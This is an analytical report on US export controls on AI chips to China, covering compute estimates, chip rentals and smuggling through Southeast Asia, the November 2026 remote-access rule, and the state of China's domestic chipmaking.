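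Support for the bill grew in November 2026, amid questions about how well the Commerce Department had policed Nvidia's sales. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet held the final votes.

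The bill would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. As reported, the ban would not cover the H200, which is one generation older. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as a permanent ban. Trump already says he wants to keep Blackwell chips from China, so for direct sales the ban would mainly prevent him from changing his mind.

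### How much compute do the two countries have?

Epoch AI used customs data to put the US share at 72% and China's at about 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. Its earlier count, from a database of large computing clusters, put the shares at about 75% and 15% in 2025, or five to one.

Both estimates could be far off. The cluster database covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and customs records can miss smuggled chips. Both also count chips by location, so they leave out any that Chinese developers rent abroad. Chinese developers may therefore have access to more compute than either estimate implies.

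If China has 10% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it has about 2 million. The H200s stored in Hong Kong would increase that by about 30%, and all the chips BIS approved would increase it by more than 40%. These increases are large for China but small compared with the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States.

Large orders of weaker chips can also provide substantial computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful chip that complies with the export rules, CNA reported. If each has a TPP below 4,800, 3 million of them would equal at most about 900,000 H100s on paper. In practice, they would do less for large training runs, because spreading a model over more chips increases the time spent exchanging data.

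### What do Chinese developers report?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. In a transcript leaked in July 2026, he told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei processors to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. Huawei could make about 750,000 that year for all of China's AI companies, and he expected the shortage to last around three years. Tom's Hardware notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

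Prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. A server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers asked more than 20 million yuan for a server with banned Blackwell chips. Companies would be unlikely to pay so much if they could get enough Chinese chips that did the same work. But Beijing's import limits and the worldwide memory shortage also push prices up, so the American controls don't explain all of the increase.

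Chinese companies increasingly save their Nvidia chips for training and run finished models on domestic ones. DeepSeek reportedly failed several times to train its R2 model on Huawei chips before returning to Nvidia's. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H200s would be comparable to those used to train the GPT-4 generation of models, according to Tom's Hardware, but American laboratories now use systems with more than 100,000 chips.

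### Why is the gap between models so small?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed. The estimate is therefore also roughly the gap between open and closed models. It is based on test scores in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which don't measure how many users each country's developers can serve.

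A seven-month lag is roughly consistent with China having a seventh of America's compute, if algorithms are improving quickly too. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a seventh as much would be ln(7) / ln(5), or about 1.2, years behind. If better algorithms also make compute 3.5 times as effective each year, and both countries have access to them, the lag falls to about 8 months. With a fifth of the compute, it would be about 7 months.

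The close match with Epoch AI's figure is partly luck, since no developer can use all its country's chips for a single model. A leading laboratory might get enough chips for one good training run even in a country short of them. The shortage would then mean fewer experiments and slower service for users, which benchmark scores don't measure directly.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. This can save much of the work of discovering how to produce such outputs, and it narrows the gap in benchmark scores without adding any chips.

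### What would China have had without the controls?

American developers were ahead before the controls began, so China's lag doesn't prove that the controls worked. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule, too soon for the rule to have made a difference. American companies also had more money to spend on data centres. China would probably have trailed for some time even with unrestricted access to chips.

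A short lag does not prove that the controls failed, because hardware bought before a ban stays useful for years afterwards. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and DeepSeek later used H800s that were legal when Nvidia sold them. Chinese companies also stockpiled memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

A ban on chips takes 1 to 2.5 years to affect new models, so the effects would have been slow to appear even without stockpiles. On that schedule, the late-2023 ban on the H800 would start to affect new models between late 2024 and mid-2026, and the April 2025 restriction on the H20 would do so between spring 2026 and late 2027. Epoch AI's average since 2023 therefore mostly covers a period when Chinese developers could still use chips they had bought legally.

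There are two crude ways to estimate how much compute China would have had without the controls, and they give very different answers. The first uses China's old share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which RTTNews puts at one-fifth or more. If China had kept that share, and Nvidia supplied 60% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, China would now have about 2.4 million from Nvidia alone, slightly more than the 2 million it appears to have from all sources. By this estimate, the controls would have delayed China by at least six weeks, and longer once Chinese-made chips are added to the 2.4 million.

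The licence applications suggest a much larger loss. If Chinese companies had received all 3.4 million chips in those applications, and each equalled an H100, they would have about 5.4 million instead of 2 million. By that measure, the controls cut their total by 63% and caused a delay of about seven months. But buyers often order more than they need when goods are scarce, and the memory shortage would have made it hard to produce so many extra chips. The estimate also counts chips that Beijing kept out as losses from the American controls.

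Supporters of the controls think the loss has been substantial. After a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies, the chairmen of two House committees said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). The evidence they heard is secret, and both want tighter controls. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that expert witnesses at a House hearing in January doubted that China was about to overtake the United States, but all warned that more American chips could greatly speed up China's AI and military programmes. The best public evidence for the supporters' view is the chip shortage, as Chinese companies have sought millions of chips and paid high prices for the few they could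 get.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. He told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, also defended the H200 decision as a way to strengthen the American technology industry. On this view, the controls deprive China of some compute for a few years but give its chipmakers a protected market that may last much longer.

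Beijing's refusal of the H200 weakens the claim that Washington is responsible for China's chip shortage, since the United States approved far more chips than China let in. It also weakens the case for selling the H200 to keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing can decline them. The controls may have caused the refusal, since a government that has lost access to a supplier once has reason not to rely on it again. But if Beijing would have pushed companies towards domestic chips even without the controls, less of the shortage is due to American policy. Admitting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and finding power for them would advance Chinese developers by about two months.

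## Does the work move to rented and smuggled chips?

Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter mainland China. For most of the past four years they rented advanced Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, mostly legally, while smugglers brought other chips into China. By one estimate, rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. In November, Washington moved to restrict these rentals, but existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences, so it's too early to measure the effect.

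### Why could Chinese firms rent chips they couldn't buy?

When a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Malaysia, only data and instructions cross the border. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

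The worldwide licence requirement of October 2023 made this less certain. It covered chips "for an entity" based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this wording left unclear whether a Malaysian data centre that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. Companies in the region generally acted as if it wasn't.

In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned against one kind of rental, training AI models for Chinese companies, because it could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that helped with such work could end up on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. This was far from a general ban on rentals. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS told genuine data-centre operators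 that they could keep using the chips they had, as long as they otherwise followed the rules.

In November 2026 BIS said that some of these rentals had been illegal all along, because the 2023 rule already applied wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. It urged companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review ridicules this as a retroactive ban. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that such rentals were legal until 16 November. If BIS tries to punish an operator for past rentals, courts may have to decide whether they were illegal.

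### The boom in Southeast Asia

As Chinese purchases of advanced chips fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the world's top ten importers. Malaysia gained the most. Its government has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021 (Latiff and Kok, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*). In the first nine months of 2026, the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) for data centres and cloud computing (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

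Thailand has 42 data centres with 3,400 megawatts of computing equipment. Singapore has more than 70 with about 1,600 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

Only part of this is displacement. The totals include ordinary cloud computing for local companies and governments, and American cloud companies have built in the region too. Some Chinese companies would have rented there even without export controls, to serve their own users in Southeast Asia.

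Share prices suggest Chinese demand mattered a good deal to some companies. The day after Washington announced its new rule, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian suppliers of data-centre infrastructure, each fell nearly 20%. But the rule also made it harder to import chips for other customers, so fear of losing Chinese tenants explains only part of the fall.

### How much compute do Chinese developers rent?

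The estimate of a quarter comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which also projects that the share could reach a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes both figures from Nikkei Asia and doesn't give the number of chips or the method behind them. It is also unclear whether the 2027 projection accounts for the new rule.

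Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China. If rented chips make up a quarter of the combined total, Chinese developers rent roughly 670,000 more. If rented chips made up a third and the stock inside China stayed the same, the number would be roughly 1 million.

One company's purchases suggest that this is plausible. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based operator of data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 120,000 to 160,000 chips. If they were all B200s, a Blackwell chip with about 2.3 times the H100's total processing performance (TPP), they would equal roughly 270,000 to 360,000 H100s. A few operators of that size could supply all 670,000, although some of their customers might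 not be Chinese.

The two crude estimates in the previous section suggest that the controls reduced China's compute by about 400,000 or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips would more than make up for the lower figure and replace about a fifth of the higher one, so the leakage rate from renting alone could be anywhere from 20% to well over 100%. Whatever the rate, the rented chips still count towards the world's compute.

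### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Estimates of smuggling are even rougher. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. Epoch AI puts the value of chips smuggled through Malaysia at more than $3 billion, which suggests a similar scale. At $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips, or about 5% of China's stock if each equalled an H100.

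These figures are much lower than the rental estimate, but smuggled chips are harder to take back. A foreign data centre can end a Chinese customer's contract, whereas a chip already in China can run for years.

Prosecutors have caught only a small part of the trade. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced one of the largest American cases, in which a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, that is about a twentieth of the value of the chips that passed through Malaysia.

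Singapore is investigating whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. The inquiry includes Super Micro, an American server maker and major Nvidia partner, which is also under scrutiny in the United States. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests. Investigators need such help because a server might pass through several countries before it reaches its final buyer.

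### The Megaspeed case

Authorities in Singapore and the United States are also investigating Megaspeed, which they suspect of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. The company denies diverting any. Renting its chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers would probably have been lawful at the time. If the chips never left Malaysia, the case is one of relocation rather than smuggling. Chinese developers could have gained computing power either way, but they would have had much less control over rented chips.

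The case became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after press reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Critics also attacked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, because his department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

BIS issued its rule on rented compute four days after Huang resigned. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but companies had already expected one. On the day he resigned, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure capacity abroad before a rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal. Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States.

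### Did Chinese developers train models on banned chips?

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States doesn't allow exports of these chips to China. DePue said the claim came from his own research. Singh reports no confirmation from the four companies, and no documents or independent checks that support the claim.

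Even if DePue is right, the companies may have rented Blackwells in Southeast Asia rather than used smuggled ones. Most companies considered such rentals lawful at the time. Investigators would have to show where the chips were to establish smuggling. The location matters less for measuring displacement, because if all four developers trained on Blackwells anywhere, the ban on sales failed to keep the chips' computing power from the companies it was most meant to restrict.

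### What does the November 2026 rule require?

The new rule applies to any data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or about 20 other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, as do 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which together have 2.7 times the permitted TPP. A developer could still repeat the run within the limit, but it would take about 2.7 times as long. Leading American laboratories use systems more than a hundred times the permitted size.

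The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one large system into several small ones on paper. The rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add together the compute it rents to separate Chinese customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If it must, a data centre with many small Chinese customers could need a licence even though none of them could train a frontier model there.

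Chip sellers must now collect evidence of how the data centres they supply screen their users, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those users. If a data centre refuses to provide this, BIS presumes the seller knows about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the compute to train or provide models for a Chinese company.

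The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. If the operator later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these five countries. Shipments to about 40 other countries already faced a similar requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies' own data centres in the five countries are exempt from this part if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, but the limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to them.

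| Activity | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Supplying chips to a Malaysian company's data centre | Yes |
| Supplying chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports monthly and Chinese use stays within the limit |
| Renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company from any foreign data centre | Yes |
| Renting compute to a Chinese company only for product or content recommendations | No, if BIS receives a report |
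| Renting compute to a Chinese company inside the United States | Not under this rule |

The exception for recommendations helps online shops and social media companies, which use AI to choose what each user sees. It doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so a company can't rely on it to run a chatbot.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already provided large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Applying by then isn't enough. The Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to an operator that applies on time but gets no answer.

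BIS will decide applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves. For the five countries, BIS will consider national security and how well each government enforces export controls, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS hasn't explained what it will consider when a data centre asks to keep its Chinese customers.

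The rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's framework for chip exports, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. That framework would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The limits aren't directly comparable, because the old one applied to shipments and the new one applies to compute in use. But for Chinese companies that rent abroad, the new rule could be stricter in practice, because the government intends to enforce it.

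### Can BIS regulate rented computing?

BIS's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and WilmerHale doubts that the act clearly authorizes all of the new rule. The uncertainty is greatest when a foreign company rents out chips it already owns, because it exports nothing to the customer. BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation.

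That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's blog post, but it hasn't become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A successful lawsuit could remove the limit on rentals in the meantime. The licences for physical shipments to the five countries would probably be safer, because they resemble controls BIS has used for years.

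BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as evidence of a split within the government. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. This may affect enforcement, since BIS must now decide licences and investigate violations under a rule that others wrote.

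### How have companies and governments reacted?

Malaysia's government told its data centres to comply with the US rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore said it was studying the rule and had asked American officials how its companies could keep trusted access to chips.

In Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, Ming San Soong, an analyst at MBSB Research, argued that data centres in Malaysia serving large American companies should cope fairly easily with the US chip curbs, while those with Chinese AI customers may wait longer for licences. He expects delays to affect chip installation first, and construction to slow only if tenants withdraw or postpone later phases.

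Alibaba's shares fell 5% and Tencent's 3% on the day after the announcement, while those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7%. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research predicted that Chinese technology companies would face a severe shortage of compute in the short term, but that China's efforts to replace American technology would benefit in the long term. Investors seem to have expected both, although one day of trading is weak evidence for either prediction.

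Even a complete cut-off would cause only a modest delay on average. If Chinese developers lost a quarter of their compute and couldn't replace any of it, they would fall behind by a little over two months, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. Losing a third would set them back three months. The developers training the best models could lose more, because China's most advanced chips are probably among the rented ones. They would lose less if BIS granted many licences.

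### What does renting cost a developer?

Renting chips abroad can be cheaper than buying scarce ones in China. A server with eight H200s cost $900,000 in mainland China in October, or about $3.20 per chip per hour over four years of constant use. An operator abroad that had bought the same server for $300,000 would need only about $1.10 per chip per hour to recover the purchase price. It could charge twice that to cover other costs and a profit, and the rent would still be less than the cost of the hardware alone in China. These figures are an illustration rather than a survey of rental prices, which the new rule will probably raise by adding paperwork and risk.

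A developer that rents chips also has to put its training data and unreleased model on machines that another company operates under a foreign government's laws. The new rule exposes more information, since operators must give details of their customer checks to chip suppliers, which must be able to show those details to BIS. American officials could therefore learn which Chinese companies rent large clusters, and perhaps what they use them for.

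The greatest disadvantage of renting is that access can be cut off. A Chinese company that bought H800s in 2023 can still use them, but one that rented better chips in Malaysia may lose them in February. Renting therefore left the United States with influence that it would have lost by selling the chips to China, and someone who wants to hold China back might prefer rentals to sales. But Chinese developers can keep the models they have already trained on rented chips and use them to help build the next ones.

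The rule should be easier to enforce against large data centres than against smugglers. A cluster of thousands of chips needs a building, a power supply and years of repairs and replacement parts. An operator that breaks the rule may also be unable to buy the next generation of chips. Smaller rentals will be harder to police, and BIS must rely heavily on what sellers and operators tell it.

### Where could the work go next?

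The limit on rentals applies worldwide, so moving to another foreign country wouldn't avoid it. This is true even of the United Arab Emirates, where BIS generally approves chip shipments. Moving would avoid only the extra shipping requirements for the five named countries, and BIS can add more countries. Norway and South Africa appeared in an early press account of the rule, according to The Tech Portal, but not in Bloomberg's description of the final version.

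Chinese companies could still rent chips in American data centres, since those chips haven't been exported. The Straits Times describes this as one of the rule's remaining loopholes. The export control could therefore move some Chinese AI development to the United States, where officials could watch it more closely and stop it more easily, if they had the legal power.

Smuggling is also likely to increase, as it did after Washington closed the legal workarounds in October 2023. But smugglers would struggle to replace the computing power Chinese developers now rent, because they would need to bring in 670,000 H100-equivalents, about five to seven times the estimates of 100,000 and 140,000 smuggled chips.

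A quicker option for Beijing is to let in the roughly 600,000 licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong. They would replace most of the rented compute if mainland data centres had the power to run them. A tighter American rule could therefore lead China to accept chips that it has so far mostly refused.

As long as AI chips are in short supply, other users will take most of the chips that Chinese tenants give up. Some may sit idle for months while operators wait for licences or look for customers, which would slightly slow AI development worldwide.

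Chinese developers are also preparing to depend less on foreign data centres. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Singh. Most other large Chinese technology companies still rely on Nvidia's software for training, so switching would take time even if Huawei could supply enough chips.

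## Do the controls speed up China's own chipmaking?

American controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, but have also kept them from getting the machines and memory they need to serve it. So far the shortage has mattered more than the protection. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly with components from Taiwan and South Korea. Chinese companies are unlikely to close that gap before 2030, though they could narrow it a good deal in the 2030s.

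### Why a ban might help Chinese chipmakers

A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to choose a slower Huawei chip with unfamiliar software. If a ban stops it from buying Nvidia's, Huawei gains a customer. Customers' payments fund Huawei's research, and their engineers find faults in its products. A ban also gives the Chinese government a reason to subsidise domestic chips, since foreign supply has proved unreliable. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a review of the debate, cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argues on these grounds that the controls create competitors in an industry the United States dominates. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease."

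Some figures fit this substitution argument. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in annual revenue from AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. Chinese toolmakers supplied less than a tenth of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The brokerage Bernstein expects their share to reach 52% in 2028, according to the Vietnamese news report *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* from Soha.

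But China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, possibly a year earlier. So the 2022 rules didn't start the effort, though earlier restrictions could have affected it. The United States had put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

A government that wants an industry may also be unable to buy what the industry needs. Gregory Allen, an export-control analyst whom ICLE quotes, says the controls limited SMIC's 7-nanometre output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, although SMIC had planned for hundreds of thousands.

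Much of the disagreement comes from treating controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools as one policy. A ban on chips increases demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on tools limits how many substitutes Chinese fabs can make. Thompson himself would drop the controls on finished chips and strengthen those on equipment. Huawei would gain more from the protected market if it could fill the orders.

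### Lithography without EUV

SMIC prints its best chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV and so draws coarser lines. The more advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water under the lens. To get even finer lines, SMIC splits the pattern for one layer across several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so output falls and more chips fail.

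The Netherlands, which already kept EUV machines out of China, restricted exports of the best DUV machines in 2023. Chinese fabs responded by buying the DUV machines they could still get. Hindustan Times reported that China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, and that its fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

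SMIC has come a long way with these machines, but they may not take it much further. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometre generation until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC to keep its twofold advantage in density.

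Chinese toolmakers are strong in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material on a wafer, but weak in lithography. They began producing their own immersion DUV machines in mid-2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). They aim to make five a year, while ASML makes 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). At five a year, they would need nearly 70 years to match the fleet Chinese fabs already own.

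A Chinese EUV prototype exists, but James reports that it has made no chips. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no completion date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian technology report.

That autumn the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a trade fair but didn't switch it on. The company rates the source at 15 watts. It expects to need another three to five years to sell a commercial version, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light sources in early ASML machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012, and ASML used 250-watt sources in volume production from 2018. Langdao may be further behind than these figures suggest, because it seems to measure the light where it is generated, before losses in the optics. A complete EUV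 machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and wafer stages, and ASML relies on more than 800 suppliers for its parts.

### Yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put it at about 40% for advanced chips that fabs print with older machines, compared with the usual 80%. At those rates, SMIC has to process two wafers to get as many good chips as a normal fab gets from one. Production also takes longer, with JP Morgan estimating about eight months from bare wafer to finished processor for Huawei's Ascend AI chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

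A die is the single piece of silicon that holds a processor. Larger dies fail more often, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of 12%.

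Huawei seems to have chosen smaller dies to get around this problem. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, the yield would rise from about 18% to 35%. Huawei gets more working chips from each wafer, but each chip has less silicon to compute with.

Export controls affect yield mainly through inspection tools and maintenance. The United States bars its own toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

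### High-bandwidth memory

The supply of memory currently limits Huawei more than the supply of processors does. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies. But the American controls of December 2024 cut off legal supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad, when China's own memory makers were only starting to produce it.

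The largest of them, CXMT, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's memory is about two generations behind the best, and Huawei has to share it with other Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware reported that one of these, Cambricon, hopes to make half a million AI chips in 2026 and also needs SMIC's wafers.

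The HBM shortage has shaped Huawei's products. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. The 950DT has HBM and suits the slower work of writing the answer, when the chip must fetch the model's parameters repeatedly.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. By 2028 the ratio should fall to about 11. The controls on memory may therefore become much less effective within a few years, unless the United States and its allies also restrict the tools that CXMT needs to expand.

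### Packaging

Chinese companies come closest to their foreign competitors in packaging. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for the rest of the world for decades. Huawei needs their skill because it plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or from more dies in each package.

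In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It has started with a phone chip and says that stacking increased the number of transistors per square millimetre of footprint by 54%. The first AI chip to use the method should arrive in 2030. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, so stacked AI dies will be much harder to cool. Stacking also worsens the yield problem, because both dies in a stack have to work. If Huawei couldn't remove the bad dies before stacking, about half the stacks would work at a die yield of 70%, but only about 1% at a yield of 12%.

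Export controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond dies together, which come mainly from European companies. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI. The United States does restrict the tools that fill the vertical connections through a die with metal, and Huawei will need those tools to stack three or more layers.

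Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips in 2028, on a TSMC process several generations ahead of SMIC's. Huawei's stacking could eventually make up for the lack of EUV machines, but it won't give Huawei a method that its competitors lack.

### Software

In software, Nvidia's head start matters more than export rules. Developers have used its programming platform, CUDA, for many years, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

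Software can greatly change a system's useful output. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia hardware ran models nearly five times as fast with one program as with another. Comparing chips by their specifications alone therefore probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

The substitution argument is strongest here. Developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascend chips work, and Huawei learns what to fix from each failure. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their models, so Huawei can see early what future models will require. No foreign government can easily stop this learning. But it is still at an early stage, and Chinese developers choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

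Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its largest system for 2026 links 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, but data sent between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published figures that would show how well the system performs.

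### How many AI chips does China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's 2026 output would then be a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips, but only a twenty-sixth in H100-equivalents.

| Year and assumption | Huawei (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's |
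|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 23 million | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | Held at its 2028 level | 12–18% |

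The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 depend on uncertain plans, including the design of Nvidia's chips, but the gap is too large for ordinary errors to remove it. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2026, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters for running models, and would produce about 3% as much as Nvidia in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM.

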